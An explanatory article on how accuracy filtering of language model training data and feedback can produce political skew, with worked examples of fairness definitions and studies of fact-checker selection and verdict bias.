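# Separating factual accuracy from ideological skew in language model training data and feedback

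## What are accuracy filtering and ideological skew?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train these models on trillions of words, mostly from the web, and discard far more web text than they keep. Accuracy filtering means removing text, or giving it less weight, because its claims are false or its source is unreliable. Ideological skew is an imbalance between the political left and right in the remaining text or in the finished model's answers. The two are hard to separate if one side publishes more falsehoods than the other, because even a perfect accuracy filter would then leave a skew.

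A developer might run a filter over 2,000 political web pages, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and find that it removes 100 left-leaning pages and 200 right-leaning ones. An observer who believes that false claims are twice as common on the right calls the filter accurate, while one who believes that they are about equally common on both sides calls it biased. Both accept the counts, but they disagree about how many of the removed pages were false and how many false pages remain, which the counts don't show.

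Most research on this dispute is American, so "left" and "right" mostly mean the Democratic and Republican sides. Findings about the two parties may not hold in other countries.

### Where filters and raters make choices

Few developers publish how they choose their data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of making the institute's Olmo 3 models.

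The raw material is usually Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages. The first selection happens before developers process the data, because website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that, among sites with a working file, 60.0% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler. The share for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. Compliance is voluntary, and the study did not measure the effect on any training corpus. Still, unreliable pages probably make up a larger share of what a crawler that obeys robots.txt can collect than of the web as a whole.

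The next step is filtering, which the Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, repetitive pages and anything not in English, which cut the total by 84.6%. Removing duplicates brought it down to 9.7 billion. Then one classifier (a small program that sorts documents into classes) assigned each page to one of 24 topics, including "Politics", and another gave it a quality score. The team trained the quality classifier on chatbot conversations and question-and-answer text as examples of good writing, with a sample of general web text for contrast.

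In one illustrative setting, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times. To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and used their test results to predict which mixture would do best. That mixture was heavy in science and software, which leaves less room for other subjects.

Next comes pretraining, in which the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets a little better at predicting each next word of the remaining text. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) defines a language model by this task. Nobody marks anything as true or false at this stage. A claim that appears often in the text becomes a more likely continuation, so the earlier selection of text determines which claims the model is likely to produce. The Olmo team then added a shorter round of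 training on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of more heavily selected text, which required further choices about what to include.

The model can now continue a text, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example answers (about 2.3 million for one Olmo 3 model), and someone has to decide which answers it should imitate. Other language models generated many of the Olmo examples. The team's filters removed, among others, examples with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values" in the reasoning. The political rule selects for values rather than accuracy, though few American readers will object to it.

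The last stage trains the model on preferences. Usually a rater, either a person or another model, compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The Olmo team simplified this step for its reasoning model by pairing answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one and treating the large model's answer as the better of the two. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. This round used automatic checks where they existed, such as comparing a mathematical answer with an answer key. Open-ended chat has no answer key, so another language model gave each answer a score between 0 and 1. Many political questions are open-ended in this way.

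Because human comparisons are slow and expensive, many developers collect a limited number of them and train a separate reward model to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of the raters, and training repeatedly makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If raters tend to mark down accurate answers that sound conservative, or accurate answers that sound progressive, the reward model can learn this tendency along with the raters' better judgments.

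Reward models also develop biases that their raters did not have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that superficial features of an answer, such as wordiness, had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence. Overconfidence bears directly on accuracy, because a confident tone is not evidence that a claim is true. Biases can also come from the starting model. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models and found that those built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to "agency" while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion", even when the preference data were identical. None of these biases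 is a preference for a political party, but they show that recruiting perfectly balanced raters does not guarantee a balanced reward model.

### Quality, toxicity and accuracy

Filters can target quality, toxicity or factuality. A quality filter selects documents for the corpus, usually by their resemblance to text that the developer assumes is good. A toxicity filter removes rude, hateful or obscene text. A factuality filter removes or down-weights text because someone has judged its claims or source false or unreliable.

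A document can do well on one of quality, toxicity and accuracy and badly on another. A polished magazine article built around an invented statistic has high quality and low accuracy. An eyewitness account of a flood that is correct in every detail but full of swearing fails a toxicity filter. A badly spelled forum post may give the right date for an election. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that the more toxic documents in two widely used corpora had higher quality scores than the less toxic ones, and that books were a good part of the reason. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and found that it gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores.

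Developers use one property as a stand-in for another mostly because accuracy is hard to check at scale. No staff of fact-checkers could check the claims in billions of documents, but a small classifier can compare the documents' word patterns with Wikipedia's using little compute. Albalak and colleagues concede that "high-quality" has no settled definition for pretraining data, and use it in a common sense, to mean text that people wrote and probably edited. Editing tends to catch errors, so quality in this sense is a loose stand-in for accuracy. A factuality filter often relies on a stand-in of its own, the reputation of the outlet, and so treats every page on a website as equally trustworthy.

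Newer filters can blur the distinction further. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model-based filter that scores each document for factual accuracy, coherence, information density, grammar, depth, web noise and safety. These scores are more informative than a document's resemblance to Wikipedia if the developer keeps them separate. If the developer combines them into a single decision to keep or drop a document, an outsider who sees only that decision cannot tell whether the document failed for its facts or its grammar.

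### Which statements evidence can settle

An accuracy filter can only apply to some statements. In a 2018 survey, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, defined a factual statement as one that objective evidence can prove or disprove, and an opinion as one that expresses the beliefs and values of the person who holds it. Pew classed statements that didn't clearly fit either definition as "borderline". The examples below follow the same division, with "mixed" for statements that combine a checkable claim with a judgment.

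| Kind of statement | More often heard from the left | More often heard from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | Immigrants who are in the US illegally have some rights under the Constitution. | Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid make up the largest part of the federal budget. |
| Value judgment | The rich ought to pay more tax than they do. | People ought to keep more of what they earn. |
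| Mixed | The 2017 tax cuts were a giveaway to the rich. | Welfare spending is out of control. |

The two factual claims come from Pew's list, and both are true. Factual claims can also be false, such as the claims that Barack Obama was born abroad and that the Bush administration staged the attacks of September 11, 2001. A claim is factual if records and observations could show it to be wrong.

Value judgments can't be checked this way. Two people could agree on every figure about incomes and taxes and still disagree about who ought to pay, and more figures wouldn't prove either of them wrong. A statement that combines facts and values has to be split before its factual part can be checked. Tax data can show how much each income group gained from the 2017 cuts, but not whether it is fair to call them a "giveaway". A rater who labels the whole statement "false" because he dislikes that word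 has recorded a political judgment as a factual one.

Raters are likely to make that mistake in a partisan direction. Scripps News reported that in the Pew survey of around 5,000 adults, both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to call a statement factual if it favored their own party, even when it was an opinion. Only 26% of respondents identified all of the factual statements. The respondents were untrained members of the public, so professional raters may do better, but politics can still influence how people sort fact from opinion.

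### Lean, base rate and slant

Lean is the political side, left or right, that someone has assigned to a document, statement, source or person. It is separate from accuracy. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to classify samples from six training datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios ranging from 1.66 to 6.29 to one. The highest ratio was in a set of example answers for fine-tuning an Olmo 3 model.

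Labels of political lean also contain errors. On a test set of news articles, Ceron and colleagues' classifier recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Anyone who counts how many pages a filter removes from each side relies on labels like these, and can find an imbalance that the labelling errors created.

The base rate is the share of a group's documents or claims that are false. The two observers of the 2,000 pages agree about the removals but not the base rates. She thinks the right's base rate is twice the left's, while he thinks the two are about equal.

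Slant is a systematic preference for one political side that differences in accuracy do not explain. Ceron and colleagues found a surplus of left-leaning documents in samples of datasets that developers had already assembled. This surplus is a skew, but it is not yet evidence that any filter is slanted. Ceron and colleagues did not check which documents were true, and the surplus may have already existed on the web before the datasets were assembled.

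### Four sources of an uneven outcome

The removal of 100 left-leaning and 200 right-leaning pages could come about in four ways, and the totals would look identical in each.

One side's pages may in fact be false more often. If 100 of the left-leaning pages and 200 of the right-leaning pages are false, and the filter catches exactly those, the first observer is right. The filter has no slant, even though it catches more right-leaning pages.

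Biased labels can lead a filter to remove the same totals but different pages. Suppose 100 pages on each side are false, but the raters also mark 100 true right-leaning pages as false. A filter trained on their labels will remove 100 left-leaning pages and 200 right-leaning ones. It will also pass any test that uses the same labels as the answer key, so this kind of error is hard to detect from inside the project.

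Crude proxies for accuracy can skew a filter even if nobody involved holds a political opinion. A filter might treat informal, first-person writing as a sign of unreliability, and 100 of the left-leaning pages and 200 of the right-leaning ones might be written that way. The GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt gave lower scores to first- and second-person writing, and to school newspapers from rural areas, where American voters tend to be more conservative. A proxy based on the source works in a similar way, because a low rating for an outlet also counts against its accurate pages. In another setting, either kind of proxy could affect the left more, depending on how each side writes and where it publishes.

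The fourth source is uneven selection of what gets checked. If 200 pages on each side are false, and fact-checkers examine every right-leaning page but only a random half of the left-leaning ones, they will find all 200 false pages on the right but only about 100 on the left. Every label they issue is correct, so reviewing their decisions one by one won't reveal the skew, which comes from the left-leaning pages they didn't check.

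Several of these can operate together, and they can cancel each other out. If there were actually 100 false left-leaning pages and 200 false right-leaning ones, raters who caught all the false left-leaning pages but missed half of the false right-leaning ones would remove 100 from each side, and the filter would look fair.

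## When does an uneven removal rate show bias?

An uneven removal rate shows bias only when differences in accuracy cannot account for it. A filter removes false documents that it catches and true documents that it mistakes for false ones, so for each lean:

removal rate = (share of false documents caught × base rate) + (false removal rate × (1 − base rate))

The share of false documents caught is the filter's catch rate.

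### Two filters with the same removal rates

Suppose a filter processes 100,000 left-leaning and 100,000 right-leaning documents. In case A, 5% of the left-leaning documents and 10% of the right-leaning ones are false. On both sides, the filter removes 80% of the false documents and 2% of the true ones. It therefore removes 5.9% of the left-leaning documents (0.80 × 5% + 0.02 × 95%) and 9.8% of the right-leaning ones (0.80 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%).

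In case B, 5% of the documents on each side are false. The filter again catches 80% of the false documents on each side, but it wrongly removes 2% of the true left-leaning documents and about 6.1% of the true right-leaning ones. Its overall removal rates are again 5.9% for left-leaning documents and 9.8% for right-leaning ones.

| | Left (both cases) | Right, case A | Right, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
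| False documents | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| False documents removed | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| True documents removed | 1,900 | 1,800 | 5,800 |
| All documents removed | 5,900 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| False removal rate | 2% | 2% | 6.1% |
| Share of removed documents that are false | 68% | 82% | 41% |

The filter in case A has no slant, while the filter in case B is three times as likely to remove a true document if it leans right. Both produce the same removal counts, 5,900 and 9,800, so the counts alone can't distinguish them, and a bigger sample would not help. The formula has three unknowns for each side (the base rate, the catch rate and the false removal rate), and many combinations of them give the same total. The 9.8% could even come from a filter that is lenient toward right-leaning documents. If 14% of those documents were false, a filter that caught only 60% of the false ones and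 wrongly removed 1.6% of the true ones would also remove 9.8%.

### Three definitions of neutrality

People who call a filter neutral can mean different things. A filter has equal removal rates if it removes the same share of each side's documents. It has equal error rates if its catch rate and its false removal rate are each the same on both sides. It has equal precision if the same share of the documents it removes from each side are false. Chouldechova (2017) defines all three in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, under the names statistical parity, error rate balance and predictive parity.

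The filter in case A has equal error rates but fails the other two tests in opposite directions. Right-leaning publishers can complain that it removes more from the right, while left-leaning publishers can complain that 32% of the left-leaning documents it removes are true, compared with 18% of the right-leaning ones.

These definitions became prominent through a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) recounts the reply from the program's makers that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. Both statements were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white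 defendants were rearrested, and when the rates differ that much, a program usually cannot meet both sides' standards of fairness.

Whether the moderation of political content counts as biased can also depend on the definition of bias. *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2020) examined 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos. Comments were significantly more likely to disappear under right-leaning videos, so YouTube failed the test of equal removal. But comments under those videos also contained more swearing, and the videos drew more dislikes. Among comments that were similar on these and other features, including whether fact-checkers had found misinformation in the video, the difference was no longer significant.

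This second comparison resembles a test of equal error rates, except that it uses measured features in place of the correct decision. It is convincing only if those features are good reasons to remove a comment. Swearing may be a good reason, but it is harder to see why viewers' dislike of a video should count against a comment on it.

### Why the definitions conflict

Equal error rates and equal precision usually cannot hold together when base rates differ. Write p for one side's base rate, c for the catch rate, f for the false removal rate and v for precision. As shares of all the documents on that side, the filter removes cp that are false and f(1 − p) that are true. Precision is the false part of the total:

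v = cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

Rearranging this gives the relation that Chouldechova uses:

f / c = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v]

If the error rates are equal, f / c is the same for both sides. The side with the higher base rate has the larger p / (1 − p), so its (1 − v) / v must be smaller and its precision higher. If the filter catches any false documents, precision can be equal on both sides only when the filter never removes a true document, which makes f zero and precision 100%.

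In case A, f / c is 0.025 on both sides. A developer could raise precision for left-leaning documents to 82% by cutting their false removal rate to about 0.95% while still catching 80% of the false ones. But true right-leaning documents would then be about twice as likely as true left-leaning ones to be removed by mistake.

Equal removal conflicts with equal error rates for a simpler reason. If c and f are the same on both sides, subtracting one removal rate from the other leaves:

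difference in removal rates = difference in base rates × (c − f)

In case A this is 5 percentage points × 0.78, or 3.9 points, the whole gap between 5.9% and 9.8%. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or c equals f. If c equals f, the filter is useless because it removes true and false documents at the same rate.

A filter can have equal removal rates and equal precision on both sides. In case A, it could remove 5,900 documents from each side with 68% precision on both. But it would then catch only 4,000 of the 10,000 false right-leaning documents, and about 6.4% of the right-leaning documents left in the corpus would be false, against 1.1% of the left-leaning ones. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) also requires the documents that a filter keeps to be equally reliable on both sides. It proves that, with this added requirement, no useful but imperfect filter can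 satisfy any two of the three definitions when base rates differ.

Many filters give each document a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) sets three conditions for fair scores. The scores must be calibrated on each side, so that 30% of the documents with a score of 0.3 are false. True documents must get the same average score on both sides, and so must false documents. All three conditions can hold only if both sides have the same share of false documents or the scores are perfect.

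The figures from case A are enough to show why. Calibration means that the scores on each side add up to the number of false documents there. Let x be the average score of a true document and y the average score of a false one, the same on both sides:

Left: 95,000x + 5,000y = 5,000

Right: 90,000x + 10,000y = 10,000

These simplify to 19x + y = 1 and 9x + y = 1, whose only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Every true document must therefore score 0 and every false one 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions.

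A developer might settle for near-equality. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximate versions of their conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect scores. However, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) find in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models can have nearly equal error rates and nearly equal precision at the same time, even with a moderate gap in base rates. They suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in the false positive rate (here, the false removal rate) may be acceptable in some settings.

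A five-point tolerance on the gap between false removal rates seems too loose for a filter that removes few true documents. The rates in case B are only 4.1 points apart, so the filter would pass even though it makes three times as many mistakes with true right-leaning documents. A limit on the ratio between the two rates would flag this filter.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds another exception, in which equal error rates and equal precision become compatible because people change their behaviour in response to the rule. This might matter on a social network, where users find out that a post has been removed, but less so for training data, because publishers rarely learn that a filter has dropped their pages.

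### The case for each definition

The best argument for equal removal is that training text gives a model arguments and values as well as facts. A page with a false statistic about welfare may also contain an argument about fairness that no evidence could refute. If a filter removes more pages from one side, the model sees less of how that side reasons, whatever the two sides' error rates. *Two-Sided Fairness in Non-Personalised Recommendations* (2020) treats balance between left- and right-leaning articles as a goal in its own right. In its tests on Norwegian newspapers, voting methods chosen to be fair to readers produced politically unbalanced selections, so fairness to readers and political balance needed separate attention.

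However, this is an argument about the finished corpus. If a corpus starts with two left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, equal removal rates will leave it at two to one. Someone who wants both sides equally represented should set a target for the final mixture, and might need very unequal removal rates to reach it.

Equal removal is also easier to check, because nobody has to decide what is true. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds that a rule requiring equal selection rates is robust to the kinds of biased label the paper studied, unlike rules based on error rates. However, equal totals do not guarantee that the filter removed the right documents. A filter could remove 5,900 documents from each side, but take mostly false ones from the left and mostly true ones from the right.

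The main objection to equal removal rates is that they ignore what the documents contain. In *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues describe how a team at Facebook assessed its moderation systems, and they reject removing an equal share of posts from every group regardless of how much bullying each group posts. Evening out removals can also harm readers. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (2022) points out that conservative readers became more likely to see misinformation after Facebook responded to complaints of bias by reducing its scrutiny of some conservative sources. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) does use equal outcomes for extreme-left and extreme-right websites as its measure of fairness, but says its method is unlikely to achieve them fully because reliability labels are correlated with political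 lean.

Comparing removal rates can still be a useful first check. The four-fifths rule, a well-known version for American employers, flags a hiring test if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that it is a crude test and not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. The result also depends on whether one compares the documents kept or the documents removed. In both case A and case B, the filter keeps 90.2% of right-leaning and 94.1% of left-leaning documents, a ratio of 0.96, which passes easily. The ratio of the removal rates, 5.9% to 9.8%, is 0.60, which fails.

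One argument for equal error rates is that someone who writes something true should not face a higher risk of mistaken removal because of her politics. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, show that under certain conditions equal error rates are equivalent to an absence of envy between individuals. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that precision bears on what we should believe about someone with a given score, while error rates bear on how we should treat people. She regards unequal error rates as a reason to suspect unfairness, possibly from biased data, but not as proof of it.

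Easy cases can make error rates misleading. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of posts such as "Happy birthday!", which no moderation system would remove but which still count in the denominator of the false removal rate. Suppose the right-leaning sites in case B also published 195,000 accurate sports results, and the filter kept them all. The right's false removal rate would fall from 6.1% to 2%, equal to the left's, although the filter would still wrongly remove the same 5,800 documents. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing similar documents, such as articles on the same political topic.

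The argument for equal precision is that removal should be equally strong evidence that a document is false, whichever way the document leans. If 82% of removed right-leaning documents are false but only 68% of removed left-leaning ones are, users have a reason to trust the filter less when it removes left-leaning documents. Long defends calibration, a closely related standard, with the example of a caving trip that excludes people over six feet tall. The organisers know only the length of each person's stride, and they exclude people with long strides. A given stride length implies the same chance of being too tall for men and women. The rule could still wrongly exclude 50% of the men who are short enough to go and 20% of the women who are, because men tend to have longer strides. Long argues that this difference isn't unfair to men, since the rule treats equal evidence equally.

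Equalizing the error rates would generally require different thresholds for the two groups. A filter could then remove a left-leaning document with an 85% chance of being false but keep a right-leaning one with the same chance, because false documents are more common on the right. Few people would call that neutral, so Bakalar and colleagues prefer a single threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly removing a true document is ten times as bad as keeping a false one, the filter should remove only documents with at least a 91% chance of being false, whatever their lean.

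A single threshold does not guarantee equal precision among the documents removed from each side either. If one side's false documents are mostly blatant and the other's are mostly borderline, precision will be higher for the first side.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that examples like the caving trip do not settle the matter in general, because fairness can require calibration in one setting and not in another. For a factuality filter, which measure to use depends on the complaint. If the complaint is slant, the most relevant checks are whether both sides face the same threshold and how often the filter wrongly removes comparable documents from each. If the complaint is that the model sees too little of one side's thinking, removal rates matter more, along with how much of each side's text there was originally.

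A filter could pass all three tests and still be unfair. Smola and Smola show that for any finite list of such criteria, if the two groups' data differ at all, some further criterion will detect a difference. For example, a filter could have equal error rates overall while being too strict with right-leaning articles about immigration and left-leaning articles about nuclear power.

### How label bias passes into the audit

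To measure error rates or precision, an auditor needs to know which documents are true, and in practice she has only labels.

Case B shows that biased labels can completely hide a slant. It includes 5,000 false right-leaning documents, all of which the raters label correctly. But suppose the raters also label 5,000 true right-leaning documents as false, and the filter trained on their labels removes 4,000 of these. It also removes 4,000 documents that are false and 1,800 that the raters correctly labelled true, for a total of 9,800.

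An auditor who uses the raters' labels will count 10,000 false right-leaning documents, of which the filter removed 8,000 (80%), and 90,000 true ones, of which it removed 1,800 (2%). She will calculate a precision of 82%. These figures match case A, so the filter appears to have equal error rates, but it actually removes 6.1% of true right-leaning documents. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only make her more confident in the wrong answer.

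*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves a general version of this. If a classifier looks fair on biased labels, its true unfairness is proportional to the difference in labelling errors between the groups. The problem gets worse as the classifier gets better at predicting the biased labels. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that errors in the test labels make fairness audits unreliable.

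*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. It tested models that mark which parts of a picture belong to an object, using clean labels that researchers could corrupt deliberately. On a set of celebrity photographs, raising the level of label bias from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer who relied on the corrupted labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

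Political audits rarely have accurate labels to compare against. *Yesterday's News* (2024) compared the errors of misinformation detectors across publishers with different politics, and concluded that the detectors discriminated against publishers of a particular political group. It counted errors using labels that marked each publisher as reliable or unreliable. If those labels were too harsh on one side, some apparent errors would be correct decisions, and some real errors would be missed.

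Without an independent source of truth, an auditor has to make an assumption about the records. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes two options. Under "We're All Equal", the groups have the same base rate, and any recorded difference comes from biased measurement. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the records are accurate. The two observers of the 2,000 web pages disagree in much the same way. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) argues that no single method can satisfy both views, because treating the groups equally as groups is unfair if the records are accurate, while relying on the records is discriminatory if they are biased.

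An auditor can at least work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change her conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for the COMPAS data, which records arrests, not crimes committed. They assumed that white defendants had reoffended at the rate recorded for Black defendants, but that the police had caught fewer of them. Under most assumptions about which white defendants had escaped arrest, the racial disparities were larger than the recorded ones. In the example above, raters had to mislabel 5,000 of 95,000 true right-leaning documents, or about one in 19, to make case B look like case A.

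## Who decides what is false, and are they neutral?

Developers and auditors can get true/false labels from four main sources. Professional fact-checkers publish verdicts on single claims. Services such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check score whole websites for reliability. Researchers recruit panels of ordinary people to judge claims or articles. Bridging systems, such as Community Notes on the social network X, also use ordinary people, but accept a judgment only when it has support from people who usually disagree with each other.

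Labels from any of these sources can favour one side because of what was chosen for examination, even if every label is correct. The verdicts themselves can also favour one side, so evidence that the selection is fair doesn't show that the verdicts are fair.

### Which claims get checked

Politicians make far more checkable statements than anyone has time to check. To choose among them, PolitiFact, one of the largest American fact-checking organisations, asks whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, seems misleading, is significant and is likely to spread. Two honest editors could apply these criteria and choose different statements.

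In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) tested whether PolitiFact checks one party's politicians more than the other's. They counted its checks of every member of the US Congress from 2018 to 2021, whereas many earlier studies had left out politicians who were never checked. The data covered 2,170 member-years (one member in one year), with an average of 0.379 checks in each.

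After Greene and colleagues adjusted for leadership posts, news coverage, social media activity, time in office and the quality of what members posted, Republicans received 0.033 more checks a year than Democrats. The 95% interval ran from −0.094 to 0.160, so the difference was not statistically significant. Prominence mattered much more, with leaders receiving about two more checks a year than other members. 20% of members received 90% of all the checks, and Senator Bernie Sanders received more than the members from 22 states combined.

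This is good evidence against a large partisan gap, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Compared with the average of 0.379, the interval runs from about 25% fewer checks for Republicans to about 42% more. One adjustment also relied on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of the sites members linked to. If those ratings are too harsh on right-leaning sites, the adjustment could hide some extra attention to Republicans. However, the unadjusted comparison also showed little sign of a gap, and the members with the most checks were Democrats.

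PolitiFact could check both parties equally often and still judge them by different standards, but Greene and colleagues count only the checks and do not test the verdicts. They also leave out presidents. The study's averages imply about 820 checks of all members of Congress combined over four years, while PolitiFact checked at least 577 statements that Donald Trump made as president. A training set built from PolitiFact's archive would contain a lot about one Republican and nothing about most of Congress. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool trained on such data may be bad at judging the claims of less prominent politicians.

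*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and another American fact-checker, Snopes, examined between 2008 and 2023. Similar numbers mainly mentioned Republicans (4,403) and Democrats (4,455). But the odds of mentioning a Democrat were 88.1% higher for false statements than for true ones, while the odds of mentioning a Republican were 26.5% lower for false statements.

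This does not mean that Democrats made more of the false statements. Someone who spreads a false rumour about a Democrat is probably an opponent, and when Chuai and colleagues combined the mentions with a measure of hostile language, the false statements favoured Republicans on average. Because the dataset contains only statements that fact-checkers chose, it cannot show whether false attacks on Democrats were more common or just more likely to be checked. This analysis also doesn't measure how often each party's own claims are false.

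### Whether fact-checkers reach the same verdict

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the verdicts of different organisations. They took 513 of Trump's statements as president that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse, and looked for them in a *Washington Post* database of 30,573 false or misleading claims. They could not find 116 (22.6%) of the statements.

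Markowitz and colleagues attribute the missing statements to differences in which statements the fact-checkers chose to check. But the database contained only claims to which the *Post* had given two, three or four "Pinocchios", its marks for dishonesty, so some of the missing statements may be ones that the *Post* checked and rated less harshly. The opposite disagreement was rare, since only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated "true" or "mostly true" appeared in the database.

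The researchers also searched Snopes and FactCheck.org for the claims in a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks. Snopes had covered eight and FactCheck.org 21, and none of their verdicts conflicted with PolitiFact's. The four researchers then checked ten statements themselves without consulting published fact-checks. They agreed unanimously on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher thought the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so.

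Fact-checkers agreed less about how false a statement was. PolitiFact and the *Post* both rated 109 statements, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.451. The *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. PolitiFact rated it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

The disagreement over severity matters when someone turns a six-point scale into true/false labels. Markowitz et al. and Chuai et al. both counted "half true" as false, although the *Post*'s ratings of PolitiFact's half-true statements were close to random. Chuai et al. got similar results when they left out statements of mixed accuracy, but a developer who copies the two-way split will train a filter to treat the most disputed category as false.

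These comparisons suggest that verdicts are fairly reliable once two organisations check the same claim. They don't show that the verdicts are neutral, because nearly all the claims came from one Republican. If all the organisations were too harsh on Republicans, they would still agree with each other. For Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, Markowitz and colleagues found six of PolitiFact's 11 relevant checks in the *Post*'s list, which is too few to support a conclusion. A more direct test would give fact-checkers identical claims and change only the party attached to them.

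*FACTors* (2025) looked for bias in how fact-checkers write by running a political bias classifier over a large collection of their reports. It found that organisations were more likely to lean left, although a significant number leaned right. The paper cautions that the classifier's accuracy limits this result. A classifier might also label an article that correctly debunks a right-wing rumour as left-leaning, so the result is weak evidence about whether fact-checkers' verdicts are biased.

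### Can political claims be checked objectively?

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that fact-checkers treat political facts as much clearer than they are. They object to single verdicts on statements that contain several facts, and to verdicts on predictions. In their view, both practices assume there can be no genuine political debate about facts.

A senator might say that a tax cut "created a million jobs and will pay for itself". Employment records can show whether the economy added a million jobs. Whether the tax cut caused them depends on what would have happened without it, which economists have to estimate. The claim that it will pay for itself is a forecast. If a fact-checker rates the whole sentence "false", readers can't tell from the label which of these claims the fact-checker found false.

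Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had made the kind of selection error they criticised, because they drew on organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. The paper also presents a study that found fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another, and argues that they have an important role as long as unambiguous deception continues. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain this agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

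Uscinski is right that agreement does not prove accuracy, and his point also applies to the later results from Markowitz and colleagues. But his objection is much weaker for claims that can be checked against public records, such as how a senator voted or how much a programme cost. A developer could split statements into parts and label only the parts that can be checked this way. This would produce fewer labels, and none for many of the causal claims that politicians argue about most.

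Fact-checkers disagree about how to express a verdict. *We Follow the Disinformation* (Mahl, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a study of seven Brazilian and four German organisations, describes a field of 417 organisations in more than a hundred countries. Most use rating scales, but some reject them as unscientific and too simple. Mahl and colleagues also warn that fact-checking can become a way to silence dissent in authoritarian countries. A developer who collects labels from around the world could therefore include some that reflect a government's wishes.

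### When a site's score stands in for an article

Scores for whole sites make the problem of combining several facts much worse, because one score covers thousands of articles. They are popular because a developer can look up a web address in a list without reading the page.

Suppose a low-rated site publishes 1,000 articles, of which 300 are false, and a high-rated site publishes 10,000, of which 200 are false. Both ratings are reasonable summaries, since 30% of the first site's articles are false and 2% of the second's. A filter that drops the low-rated site will remove 300 false articles and 700 true ones, and keep the high-rated site's 200 false ones. An auditor who checks the filter against the same site ratings will find no errors, because she will count every article from the low-rated site as false and every article from the high-rated site as true.

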